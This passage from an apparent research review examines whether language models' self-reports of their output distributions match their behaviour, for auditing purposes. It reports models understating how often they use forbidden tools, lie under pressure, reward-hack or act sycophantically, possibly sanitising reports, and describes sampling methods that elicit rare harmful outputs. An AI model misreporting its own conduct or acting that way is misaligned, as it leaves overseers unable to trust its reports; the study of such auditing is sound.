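Zhang and colleagues take the width of the reports as a sign that tuned models keep much of the base model's variety, which the direct prompt fails to bring out. If so, the extra options are real dispositions that might surface under a different prompt, and an auditor would want to know about them even if they never appeared in ordinary use. Alternatively, the model may be describing something other than its own dispositions, such as the world, the corpus or the distribution in its instructions, much as it would answer any other factual question.

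Questions about US states cannot show whether a report recovers the base model's distribution or describes the corpus. The base model learned the state names from text much like the corpus, so the two kinds of report would look nearly the same.

Some evidence suggests that the token probabilities contain hidden variety. Meister and colleagues flattened GPT-4's probabilities with temperature scaling, which shrinks the differences between options by a constant factor without changing their order. The error on the surveys fell from 0.550 to 0.273, about as low as with a string of sampled answers. GPT-4's probabilities for single answers therefore contained a good deal of information about the less popular opinions, but the probabilities of those opinions were too small to show up in a few samples. The same scaling reduced Llama 3 70B's error only from 0.495 to 0.469.

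GPT-4o's random integers suggest the opposite. When the researchers told it not to pick 42, it avoided 42 in all 200 calls but picked 37 in 52% of them. So the model could produce numbers other than its favourite, 42, but it did not choose evenly among them. A report of 1% for each number would have misdescribed the distribution without 42 as well as the original one.

Rewording the question gives more evidence, though it is hard to interpret. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* varied the order of the answer options, the phrasing and the position of the persona from call to call. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the distance between the pooled answers and the model's own description from 0.51 to 0.29, as one would expect if the description captured variety that a fixed prompt suppresses. But the distance between the answers and the real survey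 also fell, from 0.47 to 0.30. Since the description was already close to the survey, the answers may have moved closer to the description only because they moved closer to the survey.

The two explanations imply different results on questions where the model's description of the public is wrong. If rewording moves the answers towards that mistaken description, the description reflects something in the model's own dispositions. If the answers move towards the survey results, or in no consistent direction, the case for hidden variety is weaker. The first result would still leave some doubt, because the same error about the public may shape both how the model describes people and how it role-plays as them.

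Comparing models would be a more direct test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always gives 47, GPT-4o mostly gives 42, and GPT-5.4 gives at least 59 different numbers. If each model's report describes its own behaviour, the reports should differ as much as the behaviour does, and each should fit its own model better than it fits the others. If all three models report the same even spread, they are describing a shared target. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a similar test using an even choice from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4's single answers were 0.295 from the target and Claude Sonnet 4.5's were 0.800, which means that Claude gave the same number every time. Both models wrote lists that matched the target exactly, so the two models could not be told apart by their lists. But the prompt had stated the target, so this result shows only that the models followed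 the instruction.

A fair test would leave out the target and specify whose distribution the model should report, for instance by asking how often the model would give each answer if 200 people asked it separately. It should also use questions on which the model's usual answers differ from the corpus, from public opinion and from what the task calls for. A model could still answer by guessing how language models usually behave, so tests of self-prediction need other models as a control. Comparing the report with the same model's answers before tuning would test whether the extra options were ever part of its behaviour.

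## Experiments where some answers are disfavoured: omission and sanitised spreads

Testing whether tuning filters disfavoured options out of a report requires questions with some answers that training penalises, and a measure of how often the model gives those answers when asked directly. The safety test in *Verbalized Sampling* partly meets these requirements.

### Lists made of refusals

StrongREJECT is a benchmark of harmful requests with an automated judge that scores the answers. Zhang and colleagues gave 353 of its prompts to six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, to check that the distribution prompt did not bypass safety training. The models refused 98.22% of the requests under the direct prompt, 97.45% under the distribution prompt and 97.20% under a prompt for a plain list. The 0.77-point difference between the direct and distribution prompts is smaller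 than the margin given with either figure (±1.22 and ±1.29), and Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training remains effective when the prompt changes.

When asked for the quickest way to start a forest fire among Californian redwoods, a model listed a flat refusal, a warning that this is illegal and extremely dangerous, and an appeal to respect nature. Zhang and colleagues count the variety as a good sign, but an auditor who treats differently worded refusals as one outcome would read the list as a report that the model refuses with probability 1.

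That report may be accurate, because a model that would refuse this request every time has no other answers to list. It may instead be filtered. The model might help on rare occasions but leave those answers out of its list because raters penalise harmful answers there too, as the formula for the tuned optimum suggests. A third possibility is that the model is refusing the auditor's own request, and "I can't assist with that request" is a refusal repeated in the format she asked for rather than a report of what the model would say.

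The refusal rates cannot distinguish between these, partly because they are averages over prompts. Very different patterns of behaviour would give the same average of 98.22%, and an accurate list of five random draws would differ depending on the pattern.

| Possible pattern behind the direct answers | Accurate lists with at least one harmful answer | Accurate list entries that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
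| The model answers every request 1.78% of the time | 8.6% | 1.78% |
| The model always answers about six of the 353 requests and never the rest | 1.8% | 1.78% |

The measured non-refusal rate under the distribution prompt was 2.55%. If the model answers each request some of the time, and the 2.55% counts whole lists, then about 70% of the lists that should contain a harmful answer lack one. Under any other combination in the table, 2.55% is slightly more than an accurate report would show. The result is therefore consistent with either heavy omission or none, depending on how the harmful answers are spread over the prompts and how the judge scores a list with four refusals and one harmful answer.

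In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured that spread for five other models. They sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 StrongREJECT queries. For comparison, they recorded the single answer each model gives when it takes the most probable token at every step.

| Model | Queries with a harmful single answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
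|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B looks safe on more than 98% of the queries when asked once, but gives a harmful answer to about three-quarters of them if asked often enough. The number of queries with a harmful answer kept rising as samples accumulated, which means the rate of harmful answers varies enormously between queries. If the six models in the safety test behave similarly, many of their all-refusal lists were, strictly speaking, incomplete. But if a model gives a harmful answer one time in a thousand, five answers sampled from its actual distribution would all be refusals 99.5% of the time, so on most of these requests a filtered list and an accurate one would look the same.

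An auditor could remove one of the ambiguities by asking the model for the probabilities of categories ("refuses", "helps in part", "helps fully") instead of sample answers. The model would then have no harmful text to write and less reason to decline. If it still assigned zero probability to a category that occurs 3% of the time, reluctance to write out the answer could not explain the error.

### Questions with a socially preferred answer

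People tend to shade their survey answers towards what others approve of, which is called social desirability bias. Psychologists test for it with statements that are plainly flattering or unflattering. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) adapts this method to language models by asking a model whether such statements are true of it, for instance that it is always willing to admit a mistake.

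In the best-known study, *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits and varied the number of questions. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations in the desirable direction, and Llama 3's by 0.98. A shift of 1.20 would move an average person to about the 88th percentile.

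These results are self-reports, collected as single ratings rather than distributions, and they don't show how extraverted or anxious the models' ordinary answers were. They do show that the self-reports cannot all be accurate, since only the questionnaire changed, not the model.

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes a study that comes closer to comparing self-reports with behaviour. Ye and colleagues found that models avoided claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but expressed them when indirect prompts supplied a context. If the indirect answers reflect how the models behave, the direct answers look sanitised. But the context could also have brought out values the models seldom express otherwise, in which case the direct answers would be the better guide to their behaviour.

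The same gap can appear when a model describes somebody else. *PACIFIC* (2026) tested whether a model could infer users' personality traits. From users' stated preferences, the model identified every high trait score but at most 40% of the low ones, such as the low openness indicated by a liking for routine. Overall accuracy was 54.50% from stated preferences and 85.69% from abstract answer choices. *PACIFIC* attributes the missing low scores to a social desirability bias induced by RLHF. If so, this is a case of omission, because the model can recognise an unflattering trait but leaves it out when judging a person. However, stated preferences may be weaker evidence than answer choices, and attributing the missing scores to RLHF would require a comparison with the untuned model.

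Training can sanitise a model's behaviour as well as its reports. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) found that a model's samples shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal. If asked how often some person exercises, a model with this bias would tend to answer nearer the recommended amount than the usual one. This result is about samples, which are behaviour, so it doesn't show what the model would write if asked for the whole distribution. If the written distribution stayed close to the statistics, the report would be less sanitised than the behaviour, and an auditor relying on it would overestimate how often the model gives disfavoured answers.

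Abstention similarly makes bias harder to measure. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of stereotypes in models' choices, added "prefer not to answer" to questions with two options. Llama 3.1 70B took this neutral option 92.6% of the time on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups, but only 2.2% of the time on StereoSet, another benchmark. When the models chose one of the other two options, their preferences were much the same as when they had no neutral option.

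These are also measurements of behaviour, but they show how a sanitised report could pass unnoticed. Suppose a model abstains 92.6% of the time and favours the stereotyped answer 70 to 30 when it does commit. Its behaviour is then 92.6% abstention, 5.2% stereotyped answers and 2.2% the reverse. A report of 92.6%, 3.7% and 3.7% would be within a total variation distance of 0.015 of that behaviour, yet would show no lean. Auditors who expect abstention should compare the ratio between the two committed answers as well as the size of each.

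Two sets of results cover both written distributions and sampled answers on questions where one side is more admirable. Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations in which one person asks another to give part of a two-dollar payment to charity. Under the distribution prompt, the model wrote several candidates for each turn, and the program chose one. They compared the donations with those of human participants using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Averaged over nine models, the distribution prompt came closer to the human donations, with a statistic of 0.198 or 0.246, depending on how the program chose the turn, against 0.390 for the direct prompt. In the printed examples, the donor cheerfully gives a dollar under the direct prompt but keeps the money under the distribution prompt because groceries are tight.

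The lists thus seem to have restored some of the reluctance to give that the direct answers lacked, which is the opposite of sanitising. I would not conclude much from this, because another measure of distance from the human donations hardly changed (from 0.649 to about 0.63), and there is little penalty in training for declining to give away a dollar.

Huang and colleagues' *BehaviorBench* results point in a similar direction. They had each model simulate individuals, and also asked it once for the whole distribution of people's answers on nine tasks. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human data when asked for the distribution. The benchmark includes economic games, in which players can choose selfishly, so the models' descriptions cannot have been badly sanitised throughout. But they compared the simulated and described distributions only with human data, not with each other,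 and an average over nine tasks could hide a shortage of selfish choices in some of them.

Wrong answers, which are disfavoured for a different reason, also became more common in lists. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, it complied 34% of the time under the direct prompt, 65% in plain lists and 74% in lists with probabilities. But the prompts asked for errors, so the lists may only have made the model more likely to follow that instruction.

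A gap between report and behaviour on a sensitive question is weak evidence of sanitising, because the two also differ widely on harmless questions. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), for example, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a distribution over travel destinations and also chose destinations one at a time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) between the two was at least 0.61, so their total variation distance was also at least 0.61. Evidence of sanitising has to show that disfavoured options lose a larger share of their probability in the report than equally rare harmless options do.

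### How many lists it takes to show omission

In the landlord example, the model insults the landlord in 3% of its letters. If a list of five letters were five independent draws from the letters it writes, the list would include an insult with probability 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%. Since 86% of accurate lists would contain no insult, a single list without one is very little evidence that the model is omitting them. The table repeats the calculation for more lists and rarer behaviours.

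| Rate in direct answers | Chance that one list of five includes it | Chance that 100 lists all lack it | Lists needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 1 in 4 million | 20 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.7% | 60 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 61% | about 600 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 95% | about 6,000 |

A hundred clean lists would therefore be strong evidence of omission at a rate of 3%, and no evidence to speak of at 0.1%.

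The calculation assumes independent draws, but lists from a tuned model often aren't independent. If the model has collapsed on the list prompt, a hundred lists carry little more information than one, and nearly all of them may lack the same harmless item, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists of dice rolls did. Within a list, however, a model tends to avoid repeating itself, which gives unusual answers a better chance of appearing than 14%.

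A harmless control deals with both problems. Suppose the model also writes the letter in rhyme 3% of the time. If rhyming letters turn up in 14 of 100 lists and insults in none, collapse alone is a poor explanation for the difference. If each appearance were equally likely to be a rhyme or an insult, all 14 would be rhymes only about six times in 100,000. One pair of options could still differ for some other reason, such as rhyme being an obvious way to add variety, so a convincing test would use many prompts and several controls per prompt.

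When a list includes the insult, the auditor can compare the number beside it with 3%. If those numbers average 0.1%, the report is a sanitised spread, even if the insult appears in as many lists as it should.

In the last row of the table, six thousand lists of five contain 30,000 letters, which is how many direct samples would give the same chance of seeing the behaviour. So if a list is a random sample of behaviour, it saves no sampling. A distribution prompt saves sampling only if the model lists rare answers more often than it gives them when sampled directly, and assigns them suitably low probabilities.

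One version of the Verbalized Sampling prompt asks for responses from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below some threshold. Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold as far as 0.001 for jokes, poems and stories, and lower thresholds generally gave more varied lists. An auditor could ask for letters with a probability below 0.05. An insulting letter with a probability of 3% should appear in those lists. Its absence would be stronger evidence that the model leaves out disfavoured answers than its absence from ordinary lists, provided that harmless letters of similar probability did appear.

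### Measuring behaviour that is too rare to count

All of these comparisons need the true rate of the behaviour in direct answers, and measuring the rate of a rare behaviour takes many more samples than observing it once. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with true rates from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the original model's probability for answer x, s(x) is the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 when a judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

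(1/k) Σ h(x) p(x)/s(x).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model does so half the time. The harmful answers then have an average weight of 0.0002. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, so the estimated rate for the original is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. The original model would probably have produced no harmful answers in 500 tries. The correction works only if the altered model can produce everything the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original back in.

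The estimates matched counts from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, even for rates near one in 10,000. The paper also applied the method to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, using leading questions that did not request either. Those cases are closer to the landlord's letter than StrongREJECT is, because the disfavoured content comes from the model rather than the request. The method estimates a rate for a single prompt, which is needed for comparison with the model's self-report.

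The formula's estimate is an imperfect reference because it measures how often the judge calls an answer harmful, which can differ from how often answers are harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 appears to have a rate of 11 in 10,000, and an auditor could accuse an accurate report of understating the rate elevenfold.

Wording matters even more. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok 3, reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. The rewordings shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Phi-4, the estimate was below one in a million for the original and 19% for the worst of the 25 versions. A distribution prompt also rewords the request by surrounding it with instructions. A report that is badly wrong about the original prompt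 might therefore be fairly accurate about another phrasing of it. An auditor should estimate the rate for several phrasings and be slow to call a report false if it falls within the range of those estimates.

The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts and responses, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among others. But it estimates how often a model's responses are excessively long or repetitive across a constructed population of prompts, each answered in a fixed way, and not how often a model produces insults in answer to one request. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage.

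Sometimes an auditor has examples of a behaviour but no estimate of how often it occurs. Bloom, a pipeline from Anthropic, takes a description of a behaviour, generates scenarios in which it might occur, and runs and scores the conversations. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends Bloom by reweighting the target model's sampling towards the behaviour while excluding tokens to which the unmodified model assigns too low a probability. With the same compute, this gave higher scores than the original pipeline in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. For encouragement of self-harm in Qwen3.5 4B, the average score rose from 51% to 100%.

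Those percentages are a judge's ratings of how strongly the chosen transcripts show the behaviour, not the share of conversations in which the model encourages self-harm. Skapars and Manino also give the unmodified model's average probability per token, but this cannot be turned into a rate. At a typical 40% per token, one exact reply of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, and an unknown number of other replies may show the same behaviour.

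An example of this kind refutes a report that the model never does something. This shows little, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, and a report can reasonably omit an answer that occurs once in a trillion conversations. Reweighted sampling is more useful for deciding which behaviours are worth estimating properly. It requires access to token probabilities but not to the model's weights, and Skapars and Manino tried it on four small models. According to a summary of *BLOOM-WILT*, some scenarios are also contrived, so a capable model might recognise a test and behave differently.

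One of the eight behaviours in *BLOOM-WILT* is a benign control in which the model brings up goblins in an unrelated conversation. ChatGPT once acquired this quirk in training. Mentions of goblins suit a test for omission because they are rare, unrequested and inoffensive. If a model mentioned goblins and insulted landlords equally often, but its lists included only the goblins, rarity would not explain why the insults were missing.

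The same logic could settle the question that the StrongREJECT test left open. Rare-event estimation can measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to each query, from less than one time in a million to nearly one in two. A researcher could then ask the same model how likely it is to refuse or help with each query, and ask similar questions about harmless behaviours with a similar range of rates. If the reports are accurate, the reported probability of helping should rise with the measured rate. If they are filtered, it should stay near zero for harmful answers, while the reports on harmless behaviours should still follow the measured rates. If the model cannot predict itself at all, its reports should not follow the measured rates for either kind of behaviour. Even clear evidence of filtering would not show that preference tuning caused it, since the base model's lists might leave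 out the same answers.

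## Tests of whether models can predict their own behaviour

In a large test, Blandfort and Pawar compared how often models said they would show certain behaviours with how often they actually did. The test covered harmful and harmless behaviours common enough to count directly. The models only had to answer with a number, so reluctance to write harmful text cannot explain low answers. The reported rates barely followed the measured rates for either kind of behaviour, and for harmful behaviours they were also too low on average.

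### The prediction test

The experiment uses nine behavioural evaluations. Four use short questions. They measure how often a model answers exam questions correctly (capability), abandons a correct answer when the user objects (sycophancy), or picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points (reward hacking), and how far an applicant's age, sex or race shifts its decisions (DiscrimEval). MASK measures how often a model lies under pressure from its instructions. In the other four, the model acts as an agent. PropensityBench measures how often it uses a forbidden tool under pressure. Two use a simulated airline service desk, where the model can break the airline's policy or hand the customer to a human. The last, agentic misalignment, gives the model opportunities to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die.

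Blandfort and Pawar tested twelve model entries from six labs. Six are small or mid-sized models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano. The other six entries are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with reasoning off and with a little reasoning.

Each evaluation has several conditions, such as the exam subjects in the sycophancy test, and the researchers measured a rate for every model in every condition. For the plain self-report, they described the situation to the model and asked how many times out of 100 it would take the action. If the action either happens or doesn't, that number gives the complete reported distribution, and its distance from the measured rate is the total variation distance between the reported and measured distributions.

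The answers were scored by correlation and signed error. Correlation shows whether a model gives higher numbers for the conditions in which it acts more often, and signed error is the reported rate minus the measured one. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. If it acts in 40%, 50% and 60% of cases in three conditions but reports 5%, 10% and 15%, its correlation is perfect but its signed error averages −0.40. A model that reports 0% everywhere doesn't rank the conditions, so its correlation is counted as zero.

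A good correlation would not by itself show self-knowledge. If every model gives in more often on moral philosophy than on arithmetic, a model could predict its own pattern from text about AI assistants in its training data. As the main control, the researchers therefore asked the models the same question about "capable AI agents in general". They also predicted each model's behaviour from the other models' answers about themselves and from the other models' measured rates.

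| Source of the prediction | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-report | +0.04 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| Plain question about AI agents in general | +0.16 | 0.27 | −0.07 |
| Self-prediction after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| Prediction about AI agents in general, same items | +0.28 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, same items | +0.35 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
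| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | 0.18 | −0.01 |

Seeing the exact items improved models' self-predictions, but the correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a model's rates. Asking about AI agents in general, with the same items shown, worked just as well. The correlation for self-predictions was 0.03 lower than for the generic predictions, with a 95% interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher, so any benefit from self-knowledge is probably small.

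The +0.35 for other models' answers may be inflated because it comes from an average over several models, and averaging removes noise. Another comparison avoids this problem by scoring each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated with the answering model's own behaviour at +0.27 and with other models' behaviour at +0.25.

These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing individual to know. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of the variation that is specific to a model as

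1 − (r_pool / c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share is about 0.04 for capability, so failure there is uninformative. It is about 0.97 for breaking the airline's policy, but in that test the model sees only the opening of a long conversation, and there are only seven conditions to rank. DiscrimEval is a better test. About three-quarters of its variation is specific to the model, and the prompt can show everything that the decision depends on. Self-prediction and the generic question both scored +0.26 on it.

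Records of past behaviour did not give models an advantage in predicting themselves either. When a model saw its own measured rates for some conditions and predicted the rest, the correlation was +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record, reached +0.28. Claude might be a better analyst, so six models also read one another's records. They predicted no better from their own record than from another model's.

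Frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at plain self-report. The difference was +0.02 (interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement with scale is still possible.

### Reports that flatter the model

Asking a model about itself changed its answers but did not make them more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate is bad, the reported rate was 0.15 lower when the question was about the model itself than when it was about AI agents in general. When the model could see the exact items, the difference was 0.09. On capability, where a high rate is good, asking about the model itself raised the answer by 0.07. A general preference for low numbers would not produce both shifts. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the claims they fixed in advance, such as the prediction that self-reports would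 be too low.

The table gives the mean signed error for the plain question.

| Evaluation | Question about the model itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| Reward hacking | −0.02 | +0.31 |
| Breaking airline policy | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| PropensityBench | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| Agentic misalignment | −0.33 | −0.17 |
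| Capability (a high rate is good) | −0.08 | −0.15 |

Models can describe themselves more favourably than other agents and still be accurate about themselves. On reward hacking, their average answer about themselves was nearly right, but they greatly overestimated how often other agents cheat. On PropensityBench, most of the understatement remains when the question is about AI agents in general, which suggests that the models view AI assistants in general too favourably. Replacing "you" with "AI agents" removes much of the bias on average, but it does not make the answers more accurate. The plain question's mean absolute error was slightly higher for AI agents in general (0.27) than for the model itself (0.25).

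On PropensityBench, all twelve entries predicted that they would use the forbidden tool essentially 0% of the time in every condition. The signed error of −0.42 implies that the nine entries included in the score used it about 42% of the time on average. The other three, GPT-5.5 in both settings and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, never used it in the test conditions, so their prediction was correct. An auditor could not have told from the answer alone which group a model belonged to. For the nine, the report assigns zero probability to something the model does often, so KL(π‖q) is infinite.

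Describing the behaviour more explicitly made some reports even lower. In the reward-hacking test, the researchers added an explanation of what they measured, which made clear that the behaviour was choosing a wrong answer for points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average answer fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 44% to 8%, although the behaviour being predicted had not changed. When models predicted their capability, which involves no misconduct, the same kind of explanation slightly improved their predictions.

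Blandfort and Pawar found that models tend to answer "would you" questions with a statement of policy ("I would not"), but answer questions about AI agents in general with an estimate of frequency. Some of the zeros may therefore be statements of policy rather than predictions. In a comparison of wordings, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly 0, against 49% of those about AI agents in general. A distribution prompt that asks for a list of sample answers doesn't invite a statement of policy in the same way, so the flattering shift may be smaller there, though the experiment did not test such prompts.

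### Looking for knowledge behind the denials

A model that reports 0% might still have information about which situations make it misbehave. To test this, the researchers described two situations and asked the model which one made it more likely to take the action. The model can answer without reporting any particular rate, but it has to rank the two situations, which identical answers of 0% don't do.

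On PropensityBench, this paired comparison reached a correlation of +0.21, compared with zero for plain self-report, and its average across the evaluations was +0.22. So it recovers some information about risky situations even though the model denies it would misbehave. But the generic question did at least as well on PropensityBench, at +0.26, so the recovered information could be about AI assistants in general. A paired comparison also gives no rates, so it could help an auditor decide where to sample but not how much misbehaviour to expect there.

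A list experiment goes further in letting respondents avoid an admission. Survey researchers use it for embarrassing questions, asking people how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones. Suppose one group sees four harmless items and averages 2.0, while another sees the same four plus tax evasion and averages 2.3. The difference implies that 30% of people evade tax.

Blandfort and Pawar adapted this method to six models and four evaluations, asking each question 100 times. The rates they recovered had an average correlation of 0.00 with the measured rates (interval −0.09 to +0.10). This is good evidence against the explanation that the models had accurate estimates of their own rates and withheld them only when an answer amounted to a confession, since the counts should then have followed the measured rates.

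Asking for a count does not rule out every kind of suppression. The method works on people because they know the embarrassing fact and understand that giving only a count protects them. A model trained to treat misconduct as something it never does might leave the item out of its count as readily as it answers 0%. A few other prompts recovered some predictive signal, but each worked for only one model. On PropensityBench, for example, slang combined with the assurance that models "do this all the time" produced a correlation of about +0.47 for Llama 4 Maverick, but only flat denials or noise from other models. Prompts that pushed the models away from zero generally produced more admissions but lower correlations. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, which would require tests on models with a known secret.

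### The case for self-knowledge

Other experiments have found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. In the best-known, *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own responses to single prompts, such as the second word. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), these models outperformed other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an observer lacks. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) also cites *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues' paper on behaviours that models learned in training, as evidence that models predict themselves better than external models do.

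The clearest case is an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). They trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, then asked the models for the weights. The models reported them accurately, which they could not have done from general knowledge of AI assistants because the weights were random. The models might still have stored the weights as facts during training, without observing their own decisions, but an accurate report would help an auditor either way.

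Unlike those models, the ones Naphade and colleagues tested had received no special training. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word of its reply, anywhere from the first to the tenth, before writing the reply. In another, it had to predict, without reasoning first, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. The researchers then had other models make the same predictions about it. Models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021).

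The dilemma task comes close to a test of a reported distribution. The researchers collected ten reasoned answers to each dilemma to estimate how often a model chose each side, and ten predictions made without reasoning. They also had the model answer each dilemma without reasoning. For GPT-5.2, the predictions were closer in KL divergence to the reasoned answers than the unreasoned answers were. The model may have had access to its later choice, or being asked for a prediction may have made it consider the dilemma more carefully, which brought its answer closer to the reasoned one. Naphade and colleagues describe a mechanism in Qwen3-32B that also fits the second explanation. Under the prediction prompt, the model's attention spread over more of the text, which they suggest gives it a broader view of the dilemma.

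Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict with Blandfort and Pawar. A model asked to predict the third word of its reply to one prompt can get most of the answer by starting to work out the reply, whereas an observer with different weights would work out a different one. But to predict how often it will cave across 20 exam questions, a model must combine what it would do in many situations, some of which span several turns.

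Blandfort and Pawar found traces of the same advantage in their data. When one model saw the exact exam questions and predicted how another, named model would score, its predictions fitted its own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). It had evidently judged the questions partly by how it would answer them, whichever model the prompt named. The model therefore uses information that an outsider lacks, but does not treat it as information about itself. Their attempt to train the ability also improved predictions about single responses but not about rates.

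An older comparison shows a similar split within single prompts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Laine and colleagues (2024) found that models including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 predicted their own outputs somewhat well, but were barely better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would follow. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work by Kocielnik and colleagues in which self-reports predicted behaviour when the researchers collected both in the same context, but not when they collected them in different contexts. A report about the landlord letter is therefore more likely to be informative if the prompt includes the request than if it asks in general how the model treats foreigners.

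Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Singh and colleagues argue that it requires a model to have privileged access to its own states and to represent them as its own. They re-examined experiments in which Llama 3.1 8B predicted labels computed from its internal activations. A simple classifier given only the input text's initial representations did as well as the model. When the researchers chose labels that could not be inferred from the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

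An auditor does not need introspection in this strong sense, because a model that reports accurately by simulating its own next answer is still useful. Singh and colleagues mention a criterion from Song and colleagues (2025) that suits an audit better. It requires a self-report to be more reliable than anything a third party could produce with the same computation or less. The self-reports about rates fail this test, because asking another model about AI agents in general takes the same computation and is as reliable.

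### Reporting a distribution over answers

Few of these tests ask a model to describe the full range of answers it might give, as a distribution prompt does. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested this on factual questions with a measure called SelfReflect. By their standard, an ideal description might be "most likely Paris, but possibly Marseille", if the model's own answers varied that way.

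One test scores a description of a model's answers by drawing a new answer from the model and hiding one of its words. A second model guesses the word twice, once given the description and once given 50 of the first model's answers. If the description contains the same information as the 50 answers, the two sets of guesses should agree. The score is the average distance between them, so lower is better.

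The test compared four kinds of description on 3,000 questions. The first was the model's most probable answer, with no mention of alternatives. In the second, the model was prompted to summarise all the possible answers. The third used the same approach but had the model reason about the possible answers first. In the fourth, the model summarised a set of its own sampled answers. Scores for three of the sixteen models follow, in thousandths.

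| Model | Most probable answer only | Summary of possible answers | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

When these models were asked to describe their possible answers, the descriptions matched their behaviour less well than their single most probable answer did. Models trained to reason did no better. One cause was that the descriptions included too many answers. For Qwen2.5 72B, the summary after reasoning offered several answers on 36% of the questions even though the samples contained only one. Reports about the dice and the US states likewise included options that the models hardly ever chose.

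The most probable answer is a strong baseline because it describes the distribution perfectly whenever a model always gives the same answer, as Qwen2.5 72B did on half the questions. The models' summaries could have done better on the other half, but on average they did not gain enough there to catch up. The models could describe their distributions after seeing samples, so they were not simply unable to write a good summary. However, this does not help an auditor who wants to avoid sampling.

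Nearly all of these questions were trivia with no embarrassing answers. A model can therefore misreport its distribution even without pressure to sanitise it, which is another reason to use harmless questions as controls.

A model that reports its output distribution poorly may still contain internal information that predicts its behaviour. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict what the model would do before it wrote anything. On a set of malicious and benign requests, the probes made confident predictions for 83% of the prompts, and over 90% of those predictions correctly identified whether the model would refuse. The instructions told the model to refuse malicious requests, so the probes may partly have detected those requests rather than an approaching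 refusal. They were also less accurate when the output was longer.

### Whether stated probabilities govern choices

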